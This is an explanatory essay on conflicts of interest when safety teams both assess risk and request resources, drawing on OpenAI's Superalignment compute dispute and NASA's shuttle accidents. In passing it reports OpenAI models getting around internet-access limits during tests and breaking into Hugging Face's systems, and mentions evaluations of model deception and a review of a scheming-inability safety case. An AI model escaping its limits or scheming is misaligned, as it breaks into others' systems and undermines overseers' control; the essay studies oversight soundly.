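# Conflicts of interest when a safety team both assesses risk and requests its own resources

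## Why the double role creates a conflict of interest

A safety team in an AI company assesses how dangerous the company's models are and works to reduce the danger. The same team often requests the staff, money and computing power for this work. Its risk assessment is also the main argument for its budget, so a high estimate can bring it more resources. But the executives who decide what the team gets also want to release the model, and a low estimate can please them.

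This double role existed before AI. An air force has it when it estimates an enemy's strength and then requests aircraft, and an electricity network has it when it forecasts the costs its customers will have to pay.

### The team and the people who decide

Before a release, a safety team runs evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do things such as find and exploit software vulnerabilities, help someone acquire a biological weapon, or deceive its testers. The team also builds safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers, and may write the company's risk report, which describes the dangers of its models and the protections against them. All of this uses specialists' time and compute that research and product teams also want.

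A safety team requests resources, and senior executives usually decide its allocation. At OpenAI, the heads of research and technology turned down a safety team's requests for chips, according to unnamed sources in a Fortune report relayed by Quartz's *OpenAI didn't keep promises made to its AI safety team, report says* (2024). Boards oversee the executives but have less information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. In what companies had made public by 2024, he could find no leading developer with a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, meaning a unit that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board.

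One reason not to split the roles is that the people who ran the tests know which results were close calls, which tests they skipped and how long a proper repeat would take, while outsiders rarely do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grant in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties may be free of conflicts of interest, but add that they often lack the access they would need to assess the risk. In the summer of 2026, for example, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI studying an incident in which the company's models had broken into another company's systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the model involved.

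The other reason is time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use 2024 figures to put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. They rate audits of the models themselves as the most expensive kind and the most disruptive to a release, partly because they need AI safety specialists, who are scarce. A safety team already employs such specialists. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the assessment. He considers that delay good for society and perhaps for the company, but an executive with a release date to meet may disagree.

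### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. Spevick (2003) quotes the definition in full in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. Because the definition refers to conditions, a conflict of interest is a feature of the position someone holds and exists before that person has done anything.

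A safety team's primary interest is to judge the risk accurately. Its secondary interests include the team's size and survival, its members' careers, and good relations with the executives who fund it. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, lists professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests and describes most such interests as legitimate within limits. It adds that a conflict exists whether or not a secondary interest sways anyone's judgement, and that people can be influenced without noticing.

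Management cannot easily judge a researcher by her honesty or the quality of her decisions, though one with a good record might ask it to. The National Academies argue that outsiders can almost never establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage. This second problem applies well to AI, since executives who could check a risk estimate themselves would have less need of a safety team.

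The double role is partly what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties that both have a claim to come first. A safety team has a duty to report accurately and a duty to prevent harm. It wants compute in order to reduce the risk, so its wish for a larger budget looks like part of the primary interest rather than a competing one. This does little to help the person who reads the report, because a team that believes its work prevents disasters can shade an estimate upward with a clear conscience, and so may find it easier to do than a team that merely wants bigger offices.

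Rules against conflicts of interest can also be too strict. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of an article by Archon Fung and Thompson, describes an education economist whom the rules barred from working on US student loan policy because she had student loans herself. A company that kept everyone with a stake in safety budgets away from risk assessment would similarly lose its best assessors. Fung and Thompson call conflict of interest a "chronic condition", something to identify and manage.

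### Padding and restraint

Padding is the part of a request that exceeds what the team believes it needs. A team that sincerely overestimates its needs has made a mistake rather than padded its request, and better estimates would correct that mistake.

A team's request is roughly the amount of work the risk calls for multiplied by the resources each piece of work needs, and the team can pad the request by overstating either one. It can overstate the risk, for example by reporting that a model is closer to a dangerous capability than the team believes, so that management concludes the model needs more tests and stronger safeguards. Or it can report the risk correctly but overstate the resources needed to deal with it, for example by asking for twelve specialists when it thinks ten would be enough.

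Catching an overstated risk requires access to the model and the skill to repeat the evaluations, while catching an overstated cost requires knowing what comparable evaluations cost elsewhere. An outside evaluator who confirms the risk therefore hasn't shown that the cost estimate is right. Inflating either one wastes money, but an inflated risk estimate can also distort the decision on whether to release the model.

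The opposite behaviour is restraint, where the team asks for less, or reports less risk, than it believes is right, because of pressure from above or because it expects a refusal. Brundage and colleagues describe a "structural conflict of interest" when a developer pursues speed and market position while also deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. This conflict includes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. Schuett similarly writes that staff who both develop and evaluate a model have strong incentives to ship it, and so might play down worrying results, "consciously or not".

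A team can pad its requests without being greedy. If a reviewer always cuts requests by a fifth, a team that needs 100 and asks for 100 gets 80, so next time it asks for 125 and gets 100. The request now contains 25 of padding, though the allocation is exactly right. If the reviewer notices and starts to cut by a third, the team has to ask for 150 to get 100. The padding grows over successive reviews while the real need stays the same. The same figures could come from the budget-maximising official of economic theory or from a modest team that has learned to expect cuts.

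### Why an interested report carries less information

A safety team may want a larger allocation than management would choose, and management may be unable to check the team's report. To analyse how much management can learn from such a report, economists still start from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, and the receiver interprets it in light of the sender's bias (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007). Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

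Suppose, for example, that the team's real need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Management wants to grant exactly that amount, but the team wants 10 more, and management knows this. If management took exact figures at face value, a team that needs 50 would ask for 60. Management would then subtract 10, the team would add another 10, and so on, so no exact figure would reliably indicate the need.

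A vaguer report can still be informative. For example, the team could report only whether its need is "low" (0 to 30) or "high" (30 to 100), and management could grant the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65.

- A team that needs 20 would like 30. The grant of 15 is closer to that than 65 is, so the team truthfully reports "low".
- A team that needs 40 would like 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully reports "high".
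- A team that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. This is why the line falls at 30 and not at 50.

The report can credibly distinguish up to five ranges when the amounts the two sides want differ by 2, but at most two ranges when they differ by 10. When they differ by 25 or more, the report carries no information, and management might as well grant 50 every time.

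In this example, a team that needs 100 and a team that needs 35 both get 65, although nobody has lied. The conflict of interest does harm even without misconduct, which is a good reason to define it as a condition rather than a type of behavior.

The sender-receiver model differs from a safety team's situation in three ways that matter. In the model, the sender's claims can't be verified, whereas a second group with access to the AI system can repeat some of a safety team's evaluations. The sender also loses nothing by making a claim, whereas a team that fears for its jobs may suffer badly for giving a high estimate. Finally, the model assumes that management knows which way the team leans. If real managers guess wrong, their correction increases the error. For example, if a manager subtracts 10 from a request to remove expected padding, but the team has already asked for 10 less than it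 needs, the result is 20 below the real need.

### When a growing request is not padding

Safety requests in AI would probably rise even if every team were perfectly candid.

A safety team may request more resources because the danger has grown. After OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there would have been an obvious reason to request more monitoring. The team's mandate may also have widened. Gomez and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance that they manage systemic risk adequately. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and someone inside the company has to prepare for the audit.

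A safety team's resource request can grow because the team has learned more about a danger, even if the danger itself hasn't changed. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) claiming that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, found "important gaps and shortcomings" in the safety case and attributed them more to the state of the field than to the company. A team that sets out to close such gaps will need more resources than it did before it knew about them.

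Deliberate caution is the hardest of these to tell from padding. Schuett stresses that many AI risks are unprecedented, so developers have little historical data and must rely on forecasts. A team may reasonably want a margin for error. The margin is not padding if the team believes it is needed, but a reviewer can only recognise this if the team openly states the amount and the reason.

Some of this growth is open to arithmetic. Suppose that a team received 100 last year and asks for 200 this year. The number of models it tests has risen by 50 per cent, and the cost of each test by 20 per cent. The two increases multiply:

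100 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 180

The reviewer has an explanation for 180 of the request and can ask about the remaining 20. That gap does not yet establish padding, because the team may now run more tests on each model or may have taken on duties that neither percentage includes.

The 180 is also uncertain. The team may have chosen how many models to test and may have supplied the cost per test. The figure also depends on last year's request. If the team held back and requested 100 when it believed it needed 110, the same growth explains 198, leaving almost nothing unexplained. If last year's 100 already included 10 of padding, the growth explains only 162, leaving 38 unexplained. A reviewer who looks only at a single year's increase cannot tell which of these happened.

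### Three questions, and the direct evidence

Three questions can be put to any organisation in which a team has the double role, and they apply to each of the eight cases that follow:

- Which way did the pressure run: towards padding, towards restraint, or both at once?
- Did requests inflate over successive reviews, once real growth in the need is set aside?
- Which review structure helped? It might be an independent assessor, who gains nothing from the size of the allocation; a cap, which sets in advance the most that anyone will grant; a fixed share, which reserves a percentage of resources for safety before any request; or funding from a separate source.

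There is little direct evidence on these questions for AI safety teams. As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare what such teams request with what they believe they need, or to follow their requests from one review to the next. Brundage and colleagues and Schuett reason from incentives and do not measure any team's behaviour. The reports of refused requests at OpenAI rely on unnamed sources. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" hinder safety work, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself on safety*. This is their own account of a dispute with an employer, though one would expect such accounts if restraint were common.

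Nearly all of this evidence points towards restraint, but it probably exaggerates the pattern because of how it reaches the public. Researchers who feel that their company underfunded or silenced them have a reason to speak to journalists. Hardly anyone resigns to say that their team asked for too much, and outsiders can't check for padding without the internal requests. Government departments and regulated companies leave much better records, often over decades, and most of the usable evidence on padding and inflation comes from them. That evidence applies to AI safety teams by analogy, since an electricity network company has replaced many transformers and can say what the last one cost, while an AI safety team may be asking for money to run a test that nobody has run.

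## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its refused requests for compute

OpenAI refused requests for compute from its Superalignment team, which it announced in July 2023 and disbanded ten months later. The company had publicly promised a large amount of compute for the problem the team was working on, but one of the team's two leaders said when he resigned that the team had struggled to get enough.

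### The pledge of July 2023

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The new team's job was to find out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that existing alignment methods would not work on it. They set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and wrote that the company would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

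So the same two people described the danger and announced the resources for dealing with it. This was a mild form of the double role, because the team researched future systems and did not decide whether current ones were safe to release. Leike did not want the team to audit OpenAI either. He said in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that an auditor has to be independent of the company, since people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe.

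The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would ever exceed a hundred. It needed chips far more than staff, because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human and then run that system on a very large scale.

The 20% figure did not come from a calculation of how much compute the work would take. Leike told Filan that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt whether the company could still train leading models. Of the real need, he said "we don't really know". It might turn out to be much less than 20%, or much more, in which case the team would have to go back and ask for more. Padding is therefore hard to define in this case, since the team had no settled belief at the start about what it needed. Receiving less than 20% also would not by itself mean that the team had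 received less than it needed.

### What 20% could have meant

The main account of what followed is Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), published in Fortune four days after Leike announced his resignation. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. One said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. According to this source, the team did not know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

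The two readings of the pledge differ by a factor of four. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the pledge was a share of the chips, safety researchers would have 20 units a year, or 80 over the four years. If it was a fixed quantity equal to a fifth of one year's work, they would have 20 units for the whole period.

| Reading | Units in each of the four years | Total | Due by May 2024 |
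|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | about 1 |

By the time OpenAI disbanded the team, it owed the team either about 17 units or about 1, depending on the reading. All of Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. On the first reading, that is a plain breach. On the second, an allocation of 5% would have kept the promise in full, even though it is also far below 20%. The sources did not say what share the team got, so their account doesn't rule this out.

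It was also unclear what the 20% was a percentage of. Leike said that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. Many readers thought the promise was larger. The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" and wrote of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read as including chips the company had yet to buy.

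The inclusion of chips on order makes the third reading somewhat plausible, because nobody can use a chip before it arrives. But if OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the team, and according to Kahn's source it told them nothing. The team could therefore cite a well-known figure in its requests, but there was no agreement on how much compute it was entitled to in any given quarter.

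### The quarterly budget and the flex requests

OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new, unplanned projects. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team received far less than the pledged amount in the regular budget, and executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

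Both executives had responsibilities well beyond this team, and other projects needed the same chips. Their position differed from that of an outside funder who thinks a proposal is too expensive, because any chips they gave to research on a hypothetical future system could not be used to train or run a current one. If the team was right about the danger, the harm from refusing would come years later and fall on everyone.

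Pressure of this kind pushes a team towards restraint, but the sources describe repeated requests, which suggests that the Superalignment team kept asking. The sources don't give the size of any request, so the team may have asked for less each time, or for more because it expected a cut.

The team published research in this period, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

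### The loss of an advocate

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. The episode also affected the team's access to compute. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said that he never came back to work and had no further part in directing the team, and that he was the only person on it with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

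Five of the sources said that the team's problems with compute became worse after the crisis. One disagreed and said that the team had had them from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly right if an existing shortage got worse, but they imply different causes. If the refusals began or became more frequent when Sutskever lost his influence, the case for the research was no weaker than before, but someone else was making it. If the refusals were just as frequent in the autumn of 2023, they happened despite a cofounder's backing, and the explanation has to be something else, such as a general shortage of chips or a low opinion of the research.

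Leike's words fit either version. He wrote of trouble "over the past few months", which fits the majority's version, but also of a disagreement with leadership about core priorities that had gone on "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported.

He had expected getting compute to be easier. A few weeks after the announcement, he told Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that he was "pretty confident" the team would get more if it used up its 20% and had a good plan for using more. He seems to have thought that a good argument would be enough. According to the majority, the team also needed someone senior whom the leadership still trusted.

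### Resignations and disbanding

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike announced his own on 17 May in posts on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

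OpenAI described the team's disbanding as a reorganisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the work more deeply with its research teams. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead the research on risks from more powerful models. There is a case for such a move. Leike had told Filan that one reason to work inside OpenAI was to be close to the teams that build its models, who could tell him whether his methods were useful. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes the idea seriously but grants that critics have good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reorganisation would also have made refused compute requests harder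 to see, because a group with no budget of its own makes no separate requests.

Schulman had left by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable future systems were still there. He thought people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

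Two former employees, Leike and William Saunders, made the claim of scarcity under their own names. Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". Neither statement mentions flex requests, identifies who refused them or gives an amount. Leike's "sometimes" is also milder than the "routinely" in the anonymous accounts. Those accounts are hard to check, but Kahn's sources had reason to withhold their names. They feared for their jobs or their shares, at a time when departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was changing the agreements.

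### OpenAI's reply about the pledge

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), also asked what steps the company was taking or, if it did not plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

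What OpenAI said at the time supports part of this reply well. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might end up using much of it. The pledge was therefore not a budget for the Superalignment team alone.

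The change from superintelligence alignment to safety in general is harder to defend. OpenAI had described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's wording, compute for that existing work could count towards the 20%, so OpenAI could have refused every request the team made and still kept its promise.

### Starved, or cut like everyone else

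One interpretation of the refusals is that OpenAI denied the team compute it needed. Leike and Saunders, who both resigned from the company, say roughly this. According to the anonymous accounts, the team was still far below its 20% share when executives turned down its requests.

The other interpretation is that the executives cut these requests as they would have cut any large request. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years, that every team has people whose productivity depends on it, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute. Brockman is one of the leaders whose decisions are in question, but he is unlikely to be wrong about the shortage. The team may also not have been ready to use much compute. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that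 none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely.

The leadership may also have disagreed with the team about which safety work deserved compute. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman set out an approach that, in Kahn's description, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. An executive who believed in this approach could refuse the team's requests even without wanting the compute for products.

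A general shortage of compute is a weak defence, however, for a company that promised a fixed amount in advance. The reason to reserve compute for safety is that safety teams might otherwise lose out to other teams. If Superalignment had to compete every quarter on the same terms as everyone else, the pledge gave it no protection in practice, whatever the company meant to provide by 2027.

OpenAI's log of flex requests would show whether the executives singled the team out. If they refused 80% of its requests and 80% of equally large requests from other teams, that would look like ordinary rationing. If they refused only 30% of the other teams' requests, it would look like they had singled the team out, unless its proposals were worse. Comparing the log's entries from before and after November 2023 would settle the disagreement between the five sources and the one.

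Even if OpenAI refused every team's requests at the same rate, the Superalignment team might still have had too little compute, because a company can undersupply several teams at once. Judging that would require the plans the team wrote for each project before requesting compute, including its estimates of how much it needed, and records of how it used what it received. Any amount requested beyond the plans would be padding. Projects that the team planned in detail and then abandoned for lack of chips would be evidence of a shortage, while idle chips would be evidence against one. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is a separate question, and the answer would depend on an internal document, if anyone wrote one, that defined the 20% as a number of chip-hours, set a schedule and listed the work that counted.

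## NASA's safety staff before and after the Columbia accident

OpenAI has not published its log of refused compute requests, but NASA had to show outside investigators its internal records after it lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Both times, the investigators concluded that NASA's safety staff were not independent of the people they were meant to check.

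### Who paid the safety staff

In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

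At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the booster rockets, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. His staff shrank as the number of flights grew. On the first nine flights, only one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments showed damage or a leak. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had such a problem. Analysing trends like this was part of the safety staff's job, but nobody did it, and the failure of one of these joints then destroyed Challenger.

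NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. But the safety staff at the field centres, where most of the work took place, still depended on the projects for money. *Space Program Safety* (1990), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put their budgets at about $124 million for the year. Over 90 per cent of this came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The headquarters safety office provided $1.1 million of the $13.4 million budget for Marshall's safety organisation.

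Safety officials at the Johnson Space Center told the auditors that the space station's project office had significantly underfunded their work and then refused their request for more money. They kept a "minimal" programme going with other funds they had some discretion over. Johnson's safety director had already warned headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

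GAO found no case in which project funding had made the safety staff less effective. This is weak evidence that the funding did no harm, because an auditor would have trouble detecting a safety officer who kept quiet to protect next year's budget. GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control the whole safety budget, but NASA declined, and GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

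According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA programmes still "bought" safety services from the field centres when Columbia flew, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The head of shuttle safety at Johnson was also the shuttle programme's safety manager and represented headquarters at critical points. In one review before each launch, he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

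### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, while managers estimated 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

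For a failure caused by the main engines alone, Feynman collected four estimates:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers who worked for the manufacturer were much more optimistic than those at Marshall. The lowest estimates of the risk of failure came from the people with the most to gain from a reliable engine. But there are only four estimates, and Feynman gathered some of his information in informal interviews.

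The shuttle's later record fits the engineers' risk estimate far better. By the time Columbia was lost, the shuttle had had two fatal accidents in 113 flights, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. If every flight had carried an independent risk of 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 31 per cent, compared with less than one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

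Feynman suggested that the managers either sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers, or wanted to assure the government of NASA's success "in order to ensure the supply of funds". In the second case, the budget motive would have lowered the risk estimate, the opposite of the effect expected in a safety team, because a programme that has to persuade Congress to keep paying for flights benefits from a low estimate.

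He also described how NASA weakened its certification criteria when engineers could not meet the original ones in time for scheduled launches. For example, an early rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. Cracks then appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Half of that is about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. It argued that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

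These low estimates came from management. They show that a safety officer with a worrying result faced managers who had estimated a lower risk, but they don't show that the safety staff themselves understated anything.

### The requests for images of the wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of debris, which turned out to be insulating foam from the external fuel tank, had hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. The engineers had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take.

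The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images:

- On Friday 17 January, Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at the Kennedy Space Center. Hale had a top secret clearance and knew how to request military images, and he agreed to explore the possibility.
- On Tuesday 21 January, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, who was in charge of shuttle systems integration at Johnson, to ask what it would take to get images. Some of White's employees were helping to assess the damage and had raised concerns with him.
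- The third request came from the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers who were assessing the damage. They had agreed on the Monday to seek images. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, pursued his concerns within his own engineering organisation and did not take them to the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight.

NASA's agreement with the military made the flight dynamics officer responsible for initiating these requests, but none of them began with that officer. An informal chain of command had developed alongside the official one. On the Tuesday, a member of the mission operations directorate told a flight director that the shuttle programme was not concerned and that nobody had directed them to ask the Defense Department for photographs.

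NASA made initial requests to the Defense Department but then cancelled them. Sally Ride, a member of the Board, partly blamed a "tangle" in NASA's management processes, according to Aviation Week's *Management Tangle*. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had prevented NASA from accepting the National Imagery and Mapping Agency's offer of images, the journalist Tim Furniss reported.

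Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, said she never received a formal request for images and that her team never discussed one at its meetings, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard somebody wanted images and spent much of 22 January trying unsuccessfully to find out who. She asked in the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support room where Rocha was working. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting of her team.

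The Columbia Accident Investigation Board is harsher, writing that shuttle managers "denied the team's request". Even if Ham's account is accurate, it may support much of that criticism. She was looking for the person who had made the request, when it would have been more useful to ask why an engineer might want a picture. The Board found that programme leaders spent at least as much time checking that people followed hierarchical rules as they did on that question.

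The Debris Assessment Team's status was also unclear. Under standing procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and a manager from the programme. NASA's own case study (2013) repeats this point. According to a transcript published by SpaceRef, managers told reporters that the team answered to the Mission Evaluation Room and that the Room passed important findings upward. But the Board found that the team's only guidance was a deadline of 24 January.

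### Having to prove the danger first

The engineers needed the images because their calculations could not establish how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. They used a model called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Crater had been tested with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam was about 400 times larger, at about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests with small pieces. The danger therefore depended on exactly where the foam had hit, which only images could show.

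Managers would not get images unless the engineers could show that the flight was in danger, which the engineers could not do without images. An organisation that runs dangerous operations should require proof that they are safe, but NASA, in the Board's words, "inverted this burden of proof". OpenAI's refusal of compute to its Superalignment team held back research on a future danger, whereas NASA's refusal deprived the engineers of the evidence they needed to assess a danger to people already in orbit.

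Ham gave another reason for not pursuing the issue when she told her team on 21 January that they could not do much about any damage during the flight. The Board found that managers had not studied whether this was true. Even a small chance of rescue could have made images worth having. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance of fatal damage and a 1 in 10 chance that early warning would save the crew. The images would then have offered a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving seven lives. To justify dismissing them, managers needed to be confident that at least one of those chances was close to zero.

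The managers also had a schedule to protect. Foam had fallen from the same area of the tank two missions earlier, and NASA had kept flying. If its reasons for continuing were flawed, its own rules required it to delay the next mission, which was about a month away. Ham was due to serve as a launch manager on that mission, and a delay could have held up the International Space Station. During the flight Ham wrote in an e-mail that the earlier reasoning "was lousy then and still is". The Board concluded that her attention had already shifted from the threat facing Columbia to the consequences for later flights.

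Several people held back from pressing their concerns, including Rocha, by his own account. Other engineers described their worries in e-mails that never reached the Mission Management Team. Some ran simulations of a landing with a blown tyre "after hours", which the Board took as a sign of reluctance to use the official channels. The debris team's briefing in the Mission Evaluation Room took 40 minutes, and managers then cut it to a three-minute item at Ham's meeting.

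The safety staff had people in all three groups, but they were largely silent, and it is less clear why. The Board blamed a lack of "capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program". More courage would have helped if they were worried and said nothing, but they may not have known enough to worry, in which case they needed engineers and laboratories of their own.

Accident inquiries, like public resignations from AI companies, are more likely to reveal safety staff who held back than staff who asked for too much, because governments set up inquiries after somebody has underestimated a danger. They are good evidence that pressure can silence people who assess risk, but we can't use them to estimate how often NASA's safety staff asked for more than they needed.

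### A technical authority outside the programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think better procedures would be enough. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements, and it could waive those requirements. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick. The programme was tracking 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

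The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would maintain the technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The Board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have independent resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

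Under these rules, engineers who wanted the foam strike classified as an anomaly would have taken the question to people who had nothing to lose if the next flight was late. Programme managers would have found it harder to treat the strike as a routine maintenance matter, although the recommendation did not say that the authority should control access to military images.

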